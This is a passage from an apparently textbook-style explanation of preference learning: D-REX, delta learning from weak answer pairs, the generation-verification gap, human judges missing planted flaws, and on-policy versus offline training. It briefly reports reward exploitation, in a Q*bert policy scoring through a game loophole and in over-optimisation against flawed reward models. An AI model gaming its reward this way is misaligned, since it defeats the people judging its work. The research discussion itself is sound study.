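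A policy can beat its demonstrator without meeting this condition. The condition also assumes much of what we want to prove, because a policy is unlikely to get close to the best one unless the learned reward was already good. In RLHF a single score covers the whole answer, so errors don't build up from step to step and the last term is just $2\epsilon_r$. But $\epsilon_r$ is the worst error on any possible answer, which could be huge for text. A policy trained to get high scores will tend to produce answers with such errors, which leads to over-optimisation.

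### Rankings without a judge

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), the algorithm in the same paper, needs no judge because it deliberately generates worse examples. It first trains a clone of the demonstrator by behavioural cloning. The clone then plays with some of its moves replaced by random ones, from 2% of moves up to all of them in the Atari experiments. D-REX ranks the results by noise level, on the assumption that more noise means worse play, and passes them to T-REX. The ranked examples run from random play up to roughly the demonstrator's level, so anything above that level is extrapolation.

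The table compares D-REX's policies with the best demonstration and with plain behavioural cloning. Hopper and HalfCheetah are simulated robots that have to move forward, and the rest are Atari games.

| | Best demonstration | Behavioural cloning | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
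| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the method performs. The Q\*bert score came from a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points. On Pong, D-REX did worse than a policy rewarded only for how long it stayed in play.

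The Hopper result is also weaker evidence for rankings than it looks, because generative adversarial imitation learning reached 2,700 on Hopper without any ranking. This method trains a policy until a second network can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. However, it did far worse than D-REX on HalfCheetah and in most of the games. HalfCheetah's demonstrator was barely moving, which left plenty of room for improvement, and under the theorem success is most likely when there is such room.

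### Learning from two weak answers

It is easy to produce a worse answer on purpose with language models, because a smaller model will usually give one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, even when the preferred answer is no better than what the model already writes. Training the model to copy the preferred answer would then have no effect or make it worse.

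In their simplest experiment, they counted bold section headings instead of judging quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training. The researchers then trained it on answers with fewer headings than that.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
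| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-heading answers brought the model's heading count down towards three. DPO on the same answers, marked as preferred over two-heading ones, raised the count to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. As in the bear story with fifty details, the comparisons showed which direction was better but not where to stop.

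In a test of real answer quality, the team had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and trained it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas SFT on its own answers lowered it from 63.9 to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain is small, but DPO with the preferences reversed lowered the average to 63.2.

The full-scale experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the fine-tuned model behind the open chat model Tülu 3. The original Tülu 3 preference data used answers from models with around 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used answers from two small Qwen 2.5 models, and always labeled the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion one's. After DPO on these pairs, the model averaged 63.4 on eleven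 benchmarks, compared with 63.0 after DPO on the original data.

| | Qwen 1.5B (rejected) | Qwen 3B (preferred) | Tülu before DPO | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 41.6 | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 66.2 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 7.2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
| IFEval (following constraints) | 44.2 | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
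| PopQA (factual recall) | 15.4 | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| Average of all eleven | 45.8 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 |

On average, the trained model ended up well above both of the models that wrote its training data. But the "weak" Qwen 3B was better than Tülu on seven of the eleven benchmarks, and twice as good on MATH, where Tülu improved without catching up. About a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval, which a language model judges. IFEval is a clearer example, because Tülu started ahead of both Qwen models and still gained 7.3 points. A second pairing is also clearer. When Tülu learned to prefer Llama 3B's answers to Llama 1B's, its GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 81.5, although Llama 3B itself scored only 75.7.

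### Why the difference can be enough

DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with equal weight (*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, 2025), whereas SFT only pushes the preferred answer up.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the consequence for a simplified model, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features $\phi$. One DPO step on a pair changes the weights by

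$$\Delta v = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\phi(y_w) - \phi(y_l)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m$ is the margin by which training has already shifted the policy towards the preferred answer. A feature that both answers share drops out of the difference. If two small models both write clumsy endings for the bear story, DPO on their stories won't teach a larger model to write clumsy endings, while SFT on either set would.

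Some of the small models' faults won't be shared. Geng and colleagues studied the effect of those faults in logistic regression, a simple classifier whose weights form a single direction. The closer that direction is to the true one, the more accurate the classifier. Training a student to prefer a stronger teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions. Part of that movement is always towards the true direction, because the stronger teacher is closer to it. The rest is error, which is harmful mainly when it points the same way as the student's existing errors.

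In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the teachers' errors rarely reinforce the student's. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% will improve a student that is 80% accurate. Training has to stop before the teachers' errors add up. The proof also assumes that the teachers are drawn at random, but real language models learn from much the same web pages, so their errors are probably less independent.

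### Pairs that don't help

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) takes the opposite view, that the quality of the preferred answers fundamentally limits what DPO can achieve and that it is unreasonable to expect a model to write much better answers than those. The bold headings are a counterexample, though a trivial one. Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters up to a point. They built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models, and the gains shrank when the preferred answers came from a model much weaker than the one being trained. Once the preferred answers were about as good as the trained model's own, better ones added little.

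The size of the quality gap predicted the results better. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and the rejected ones from another large model, with 32 or 14 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were so much better than the model's own that training against them suppressed good behaviour.

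Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the same idea on mathematical reasoning with Nemotron-8B. DPO on unchecked answers from a 7-billion-parameter model paired with answers from a 3-billion one worked about as well as DPO on DeepSeek-R1's answers, sorted by correctness. SFT on the 7-billion model's answers made Nemotron worse. These results support delta learning, but another experiment complicates them. Lee and colleagues also built pairs from a single model's solutions, in all four combinations of right and wrong, and every combination raised the mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Even preferring wrong solutions to right ones helped. They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. Some of the gain could also come from DPO on this kind of text whichever answer is preferred, which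 would weaken the support for delta learning, though in the Llama experiment reversing the pairs removed the gain.

Ettinger and colleagues used this method to build the preference data for Olmo 3's reasoning models, pairing responses from Qwen 3 32B with responses from Qwen 3 0.6B. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using this data on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of its network. At first, the model was less accurate after DPO than after SFT. DPO helped only after the team turned off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across those parts, so the pairs seem to have had little to do with the failure.

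A more serious objection comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, then any habit that differs between the two predicts which answer wins. Suppose a share $p_c$ of the preferred answers have some stylistic feature, and a share $p_r$ of the rejected ones. Someone who looked only at that feature would pick the preferred answer with accuracy

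$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred answer 75% of the time. DPO can then lower its loss by teaching the model to use bullet points, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help. When many models write the answers, a given habit appears among both preferred and rejected answers, so it is much less useful for predicting which answer is preferred.

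To test this, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from an existing preference dataset, in which a language model had judged answers from many models. They then made new versions of the dataset, each with answers from a single pair of models. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Geng and colleagues got a different result with the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which gained 5.0 points from one Qwen pair and 4.8 from the judged data. The difference in model size or in the pairs used could explain the disagreement. In several of Curci and colleagues' pairs, the preferred model was also far stronger than the one being trained, so those pairs test the shortcut of ranking answers by model size more than the claim that weak answers are enough.

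By adding more writers, still ranked by size without a judge, Curci and colleagues recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained. For Olmo 3's chat models, Ettinger and colleagues combined pairs ranked by size with pairs ranked by a judge, and found that each kind added something the other lacked.

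## Whether judging an answer is easier than writing one

Preference training needs a judge who can tell better answers from worse ones. For the model to surpass the people who wrote its examples, the judge must be able to do this for answers that none of those people would have written. This is usually expected to work because checking an answer is easier than producing it. The size of that advantage is called the generation-verification gap. The gap is very large for some tasks and absent for others, and for a few tasks checking is harder than producing.

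### Where the claim comes from

Mathematics has the clearest examples. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a blog post, describes multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but anyone given two candidates can check them in a split second by multiplying them.

Computer scientists use P, roughly, for the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP for the class whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that NP contains harder problems as well, though nobody has proved it. Suppose a computer must set each of 100 variables to true or false so that they satisfy every condition in a list, such as "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true". It can check a proposed solution by reading the list once, but there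 are $2^{100}$ possible combinations, about $10^{30}$, and no known method finds a solution quickly for every such list.

P and NP are only an analogy for most of what people ask of a language model, because a request for a story about a bear and a seal, for example, has no list of conditions to check. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier for people than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train AI systems to do things they can't do themselves. Someone giving a demonstration has to know which actions lead to a good result, while someone judging only the result can leave the learning algorithm to find those actions. People who couldn't have steered a one-legged robot through a backflip trained one to do it this way.

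Leike and colleagues mention an exception for tasks with few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Anyone who can tell whether "yes" is correct can also answer the question. More generally, a person who can check answers can find a correct one among $k$ candidates in at most $k$ checks. This limit has no practical effect when the candidates are all possible 300-word stories, because there are too many to check. Even for yes-or-no questions, judging can again be easier than answering if the person also wants an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to write.

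### Cheaper, more accurate, or beyond one's own skill

"Easier" could refer to labour, to the number of insights a task takes, or to formal computational difficulty, and Leike and colleagues leave the choice open. For preference training, it helps to separate three claims:

- Judging is cheaper. If a contractor needs half an hour to write the bear story and four minutes to read two finished ones, the same wages buy about seven times as many comparisons as demonstrations.
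- Judging is more accurate. The contractor picks the better of two stories more reliably than they write a good one.
- Judging reaches beyond one's own skill. The contractor can recognise a story as better than anything they could write.

A judge can be cheap and wrong, or accurate and expensive. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, note that when language models check one another's answers, beating a simple majority vote can take 10 to 128 times as much computation per question. (They brought the cost down by training a small model to imitate a whole panel of larger judges. It kept over 98% of the panel's accuracy and used 0.03% of the computation.)

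The accuracy doesn't have to be high for judging to be useful. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and a judge looks at two independent answers. When exactly one of them is right, the judge picks it with probability $q$. The chance that the chosen answer is right is then

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,q \;=\; p + p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

The second term is the improvement over taking a single answer, and it is positive whenever $q$ is above one half. So a judge only has to do better than a coin. For a model that is right 40% of the time:

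| When one of two answers is right, the judge picks it | Chosen answer is right | Gain over a single answer | Loss compared with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 30.4% | −9.6 points | 33.6 points |
| 50% | 40.0% | 0 | 24.0 points |
| 70% | 49.6% | 9.6 points | 14.4 points |
| 100% | 64.0% | 24.0 points | 0 |

The gain also depends on how often the model is right. If that is only 1% of the time, a judge who is right 70% of the time raises it to 1.4%, because the judge rarely has a right answer to pick.

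Researchers use "generation-verification gap" for both of the last two columns, which is confusing. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define it as the quality of the answer that a model picks from $N$ of its own, minus the quality of a single answer:

$$\text{gap} = \bar V^{(N)} - \bar G.$$

Saad-Falcon and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the share of questions for which at least one of several answers is right, minus the share for which the judge picks a right one. A better judge makes this gap smaller. The term can also refer to how much a judge can add to what the model already does, which increases as the judge improves. Preference training exploits the gap in this second sense.

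### How often people agree

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, even though they hadn't taken the screening test that the contractors had to pass. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, the researchers themselves agreed on 73% of comparisons, so the contractors weren't unusually careless.

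Agreement rates like these put only loose limits on accuracy, although people often read them as a measure of it. Assume that one answer in every pair is better. Two judges who agree on 72.6% of pairs disagree on 27.4%, and in each disagreement exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 13.7%, if they are wrong every time they agree, to 86.3%, if they are right every time they agree.

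We need assumptions about the judges' errors to get a single figure for their accuracy. If each judge is right with the same probability $q$ and their mistakes are independent, two judges agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. An agreement rate of 72.6% then gives $q = 84\%$ (or 16%, since two judges who are usually wrong also agree often). A majority of five judges who are each right 84% of the time would be right about 97% of the time. As with votes among demonstrators, this fails when people share a mistake, such as trusting any answer that sounds confident.

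It may also be wrong to assume that one answer is better. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that what agreement means depends on the annotators' role. If they stand in for the developers, or provide evidence about a fact, agreement suggests they are converging on a real standard. If they represent a population with varied preferences, or have the authority to set the standard, there is no reason to expect much agreement. One reader may find the seal's jokes charming and another tiresome, without either being mistaken. Some of the contractors' 27% disagreement is presumably of this kind, though the rate alone isn't enough to tell how much.

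### What judges miss

A better way to measure accuracy is to hide a flaw and see whether anyone finds it. In the OpenAI paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) did this with summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer passage. A labeller wrote an honest summary and then a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Other labellers, who had never seen the passage, listed the problems they found. They had no time limit and were told to keep going until they would expect to have covered every possible criticism at least 90% of the time.

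They found the planted flaw 27% of the time. The instructions told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which may explain some of the misses. Even so, this is a poor result for careful people checking a paragraph against a few pages of text.

Another group, who saw eight criticisms written by a language model before making their own lists, found the planted flaw 45% of the time. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71% of this group's criticisms valid, compared with 73% for labellers without help, so the group hadn't simply become less selective. Labellers with help also found something wrong with 78% of ordinary summaries written by a model, compared with 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

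Judging an answer involves at least two tasks, finding a flaw and confirming it, and people seem to be much better at confirming. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same point about software. People are bad at finding bugs in a large body of code, but if a model reports a possible bug, they can much more easily work out whether it is real. In the summary experiment, people helped by a model still missed more than half of the planted flaws. That model dates from 2022. A current one would probably find more of them, but it might also write summaries with subtler flaws.

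### Producing, telling apart and explaining

Saunders and colleagues then compared three of a model's abilities: producing an answer, telling whether an answer has a flaw, and explaining the flaw. They trained one model on all three tasks together, so that a difference between the abilities couldn't come from one model having learned more than another.

Saunders and colleagues argue that a model may be able to find flaws in its own work because recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, and they compare this to P and NP. A language model can also take in the whole answer when judging it, whereas while writing it had to commit to each token before the rest existed.

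For summaries, larger models were better at criticising their own answers. Their answers had fewer flaws, and those flaws were harder to spot, but the models' ability to criticise improved faster than their answers became harder to criticise. They could also use their own criticisms to improve their answers, which small models couldn't do. The pattern was less clear on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order, and the researchers didn't claim a fundamental trend.

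The models' ability to explain the flaws in an answer didn't catch up with their ability to tell good answers from bad. Even the larger models seemed to detect flaws that they didn't put into words. Training on a model's verdicts can therefore use all of its ability to judge answers, while a person who relies on its written criticisms to make their own decision can use only part of it.

### Models as judges of their own stories

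Motwani and colleagues tested the gap between judging and writing on short fiction, a task very unlike factoring. They had two Qwen3 language models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, write several stories for each prompt. Each model then compared every pair of its own stories and selected the one that won most often. The measure of quality was the judgment of a stronger model, GPT-5.2. According to GPT-5.2, the selected story was better than a single unselected one even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories, and it was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model at every number they tried.

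They then turned the model's judgements into a reward. A frozen copy of the 4-billion-parameter model compared eight stories for each prompt, starting with one criterion and adding another every hundred training steps. The judge was therefore no more skilled than the writer had been at the start. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three gave the same verdict on 70.8% of pairs, so if there were no ties, two annotators agreed about 81% of the time on average.

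Training also raised the model's win rate against larger models, from 12.1% to 40.0% against the 8-billion-parameter model and from 1.8% to 27.9% against a 14-billion-parameter one. This is fairly direct evidence that a judge can improve a writer beyond the judge's own writing ability, though the model had help, because the researchers supplied the criteria by hand. The win rates against larger models also depend on GPT-5.2's judgments. On another writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model to the original 69.3% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus preferred it only 59.2% of the time, and the rubric scores Claude gave fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0.

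The training helped larger models more, with the trained model's win rate over its own starting point rising from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. These figures measure the benefit of training, which could grow with size for reasons other than a wider gap. Size isn't the only factor, since a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 76.4%. Motwani and colleagues had expected the benefit to grow with size because *Mind the Gap* (Song and colleagues, 2024) had reported that the gap itself does so on tasks with checkable answers. In another experiment, removing the gap eliminated the gain from training on a model's own answers.

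Some of the advantage seems to come from comparing stories instead of grading them. When the judge scored each story separately, the trained model's win rate on one fiction benchmark dropped from 73.9% to 55.7%. The team repeated the test on health questions, with criteria such as whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment. Separate scoring made little difference there, reducing the improvement from 14.6% to 13.4%. A judge can check a list of side effects without seeing a second answer, but it is easier to say which of two plots is better than to rate one plot out of ten.

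West and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), which found that models could match or beat people at producing answers while doing worse than people at telling good answers from bad. But a model that judges worse than a person can still be good enough to improve its own writing, since it only has to pick the better answer more often than chance. The fiction experiments don't compare the models' judgement with people's, so they don't show whether this pattern still holds for newer models.

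Judging often seems to be the weaker skill on reasoning problems. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters can match the 70-billion-parameter version on two mathematics benchmarks if a perfect judge selects from its attempts. The small model was already writing correct solutions to the harder problems but lacked a way to pick them out. The 33 reward models and language models that the team used as judges fell well short of that standard, and their success rates on the same task differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points.

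### What makes a task easy to check

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, generalises from examples like these in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), arguing that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results correlate closely with quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed.

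The bear story does badly on the first and fourth of these, since readers disagree and their choices are noisy. But Wei also observes that work done in advance can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes it trivial to check a competition mathematics problem that would be hard to verify from scratch, and a good set of tests does the same for a programming exercise. A reward model is also prepared in advance, but unlike an answer key it inherits the mistakes of the people whose comparisons it learned from, so it makes checking faster but not more accurate.

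As evidence for the law, Wei notes that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he also says, few benchmarks that are hard to verify become popular. Researchers have therefore rarely measured progress on hard-to-verify tasks carefully enough to compare it with progress on easy-to-verify ones.

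Wei acknowledges exceptions to this asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks such exceptions are closer to the rule. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that the analogy with NP is circular. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy shows only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. Outside that class, checking can be harder than solving. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program stops.

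Several people replied that this compares an easy case of producing an answer with the hardest case of checking one. A program simple enough to write easily is usually simple enough to check, and the judge can insist on a proof and send back anything too complicated to follow. Another example in the discussion also involves factoring. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also hands over the primes, the check becomes easy. How hard an answer is to judge therefore depends partly on what the producer has to supply, which is also why Leike and colleagues thought asking for explanations would help.

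One person replied that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and that catching fraud takes investigators a fraction of the effort of committing it. Wentworth answered that this is only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, he argued, hardly anyone would consider themselves competent to review. A response was that, by the same standard, nobody would be competent to write papers either. In software, a reviewer has to look everywhere because an attacker needs to hide only one weakness. Once somebody points out the weakness, confirming it is usually easy, but confirming any number of reported flaws doesn't show that none remain. The summary experiment fits both sides, since pointing out flaws helped people a lot but they still missed most of the hidden ones.

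Wentworth makes a broader version of the case in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects people who delegate work to AI to have the same trouble, because they often don't know what to look for.

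Defenders of the asymmetry reply that this shows judging is difficult, not that it is harder than producing. Few people who overlook a fault in their refrigerator could have built a better one. A buyer doesn't need to find the best possible refrigerator, only one that is worth its price. Wentworth's strongest counterexample is probably code from a contractor. To verify the code formally, the customer would first have to state exactly what the program should do, which Wentworth thinks takes at least as much work as writing the program. One commenter argued that a reviewer can reject code they can't follow, so the only dangerous code is code that looks fine and isn't. The commenter thought a good reviewer would rarely approve such code.

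The defenders' comparison with building a refrigerator only partly applies to preference training. A person choosing between two answers doesn't have to be a better writer than the model, but does have to notice the difference that matters. If the judge can't see a flaw, they pick the sound answer half the time, and training does nothing to remove the flaw. If the flaw makes an answer more attractive, as an invented but precise-looking statistic might, the judge picks the sound answer less than half the time, and selection makes the answers worse, as in the 30% row of the earlier table. Training can also push a model towards such answers, so a judge who was reliable at the start may not stay reliable.

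The gap in difficulty between judging and writing therefore has to be estimated separately for each task, and sometimes for each quality within a task. A reader who is excellent at judging whether the bear story is funny may be poor at judging whether its facts about seals are true.

| Task | Is judging easier than producing? | What helps the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring a large number, solving a sudoku | Yes, by a huge margin | The rules already settle whether a solution is right |
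| Competition mathematics, programming exercises | Yes, after some preparation | An answer key, or tests that cover the important cases |
| Choosing the better of two short stories | Yes in cost, and somewhat in accuracy | Comparing stories directly instead of scoring each one |
| Finding flaws in a summary of a long passage | Only slightly, if the flaw is well hidden | Somebody else pointing out possible flaws |
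| Answering a yes-or-no question | No | An explanation to go with the answer |
| Adding two very long numbers | No, about equal | A trusted calculator |
| Checking a contractor's code without tests | Often not | Clear code, and the right to reject what is unclear |
| Fact-checking an essay, testing a new diet | No, judging is harder | Cited sources for the essay, years of trials for the diet |
| Deciding whether any given program stops | No, and no general method exists | A proof supplied with the program |

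## Training on the model's own answers and training on a fixed dataset

When OpenAI moved from SFT to RLHF, it changed two things at once. It began training the model on the contractors' judgements instead of their examples, and on the model's own fresh answers instead of a fixed dataset. Either change could explain the improvement, and comparing other pairs of methods helps to separate their effects.

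SFT and offline DPO both train on a fixed set of text, so a difference between their results comes mostly from the training signal. Offline DPO and RLHF both use preference judgements, so a difference between their results has more to do with where the text comes from.

### How an imitator's mistakes build up

The classic argument for training on a model's own output comes from machines that learn to drive. Recordings of a good driver show the road from the middle of the lane. If a car trained on them drifts towards the edge, it has no example of what to do there and is likely to drift further. SFT has the same weakness in principle, because the contractors' stories don't contain the model's mistakes, so the model never learns how to continue after making one.

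Suppose a model leaves the path of its demonstrations with probability $\varepsilon$ at each token, and that every token after that is wasted. In an answer of $T$ tokens, the expected number of wasted tokens is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big] \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,\varepsilon\,T^2 .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, an answer of 100 tokens wastes half a token on average, and an answer of 1,000 tokens wastes 48, nearly a hundred times as many. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that an imitator's loss grows at worst with the square of the length, and that this worst case can occur in an environment with only three states.

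A model that could recover from its mistakes would do much better. If each mistake wastes a fixed number of tokens $\mu$, the total is about $\mu\varepsilon T$, which grows only in proportion to the length. With $\mu=1$, the same two answers would waste 0.01 and 0.1 tokens. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced an algorithm called DAgger to teach recovery. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains on those labels. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a person as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert.

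The better bound depends on mistakes being recoverable. Here $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a single wrong action can ruin everything that follows, $\mu$ is as large as $T$ and the loss can again grow with the square of the length.

All these bounds measure how far an imitator falls short of its demonstrator. Correcting the imitator on its own mistakes can make it as good as the demonstrator, but no better. So accumulated errors might explain why an SFT model is worse than the contractors it copies, and why RLHF beats SFT, but they can't by themselves explain how a model beats the contractors.

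### A smaller problem than it looks

The build-up may also be less serious than the classic argument suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) re-examines that argument for learners that minimise the logarithmic loss, the loss used in SFT.

The older analysis measures the share of steps on which the imitator departs from the expert. If that share is 0.1% and an episode lasts 100 steps, up to 10% of episodes could contain a mistake. Because the logarithmic loss adds up over a whole demonstration, Foster and colleagues could instead bound the chance of making any mistake in an episode. The number of demonstrations that guaranteed an error rate of about 0.1% per step now guarantees about 0.1% per episode, however long the episode is. If each step is worth up to one point, the expected number of points lost then grows in proportion to the episode's length.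 Researchers had thought only on-policy correction could achieve this.

The proof has conditions, and language models meet only some of them. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. It must also be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. And the expert must always do the same thing in the same situation, whereas forty contractors would each continue the same opening differently. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert's behaviour varies, growth with the square of the length is sometimes unavoidable, though it disappears under a condition similar to recoverability. Whether or not the behaviour varies, on-policy correction can't improve on the logarithmic loss without further assumptions about which policies the learner can represent.

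Foster and colleagues also trained models to imitate a simulated walking robot and an agent that plays the Atari game Beam Rider, and varied the length of the episodes. As the episodes got longer, the imitators' shortfall, with rewards scaled to allow for length, stayed about the same for the robot and shrank slightly for Beam Rider. Simplified experiments with transformers generating text gave a similar but less tidy result. Foster and colleagues still think on-policy correction probably helps in practice, for instance by letting a learner explore, but they argue that existing theory doesn't explain why.

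It is also unclear whether the argument applies to text at all. A car that has drifted can steer back to the middle of the lane, but a language model normally can't delete a token, so if the bear story has called the seal a fish, that sentence stays in the story. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) concludes that learning to recover from mistakes doesn't obviously explain the benefit of reinforcement learning for such models.

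This claim seems too strong for some tasks. A model working through a mathematics problem can write that its last step was wrong and try again, and if only the final answer counts, the mistake just adds a few tokens. In a finished story or a short factual answer, the mistake stays in the text the reader sees. So a model can learn more about recovering from mistakes through on-policy training when it writes long working notes than when it writes a summary.

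### Correcting a student on its own text

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects the student's own text, works much like DAgger. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher's probabilities show how a better writer would continue from there. The student also gets a correction at every token, whereas RLHF typically gives it one score for the whole story.

On-policy distillation is still limited by imitation, but the limit is now the teacher's ability rather than the contractors'. It can take a model past the people who wrote its earlier demonstrations only if the teacher is already better than they are, and it doesn't explain how the teacher became better.

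A related method shows that fresh text is useless unless something distinguishes good text from bad. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) trains a model to prefer each demonstration to an answer the model has just written for the same prompt. It looks like preference training, but no judge compares anything, because the demonstration always wins. Swamy and colleagues analysed a version with a simplified, linear loss. Each update raises the log-probability of a demonstration, as SFT does, and lowers that of the model's own answer. Averaged over the answers the model might write, the second part vanishes:

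$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;=\; \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta\, 1 \;=\; 0 .$$

When training lowers the probability of answers sampled from the model, and weights each sample equally, these updates cancel on average because the probabilities must sum to one. The average update is therefore the same as in SFT. This result doesn't cover the original SPIN, whose loss isn't linear. In RLHF, different answers get different scores, so the updates don't cancel.

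When the scores do differ, training on the model's own answers tends to change the model less than copying would. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Switzerland answers "Bern" 19% of the time, "The capital is Bern" 1% of the time, and something wrong otherwise. If every correct answer earns the same reward and the KL penalty is small, the ideal RLHF policy multiplies the probability of each correct answer by five, to 95% and 5%. SFT on contractors who always write the full sentence would raise that sentence's probability to 100%. Both models are always right, but the KL distance from the original is 1.6 for the RLHF policy and 4.6 for the SFT model. The RLHF policy is as close to the original as a policy that is always right can be.

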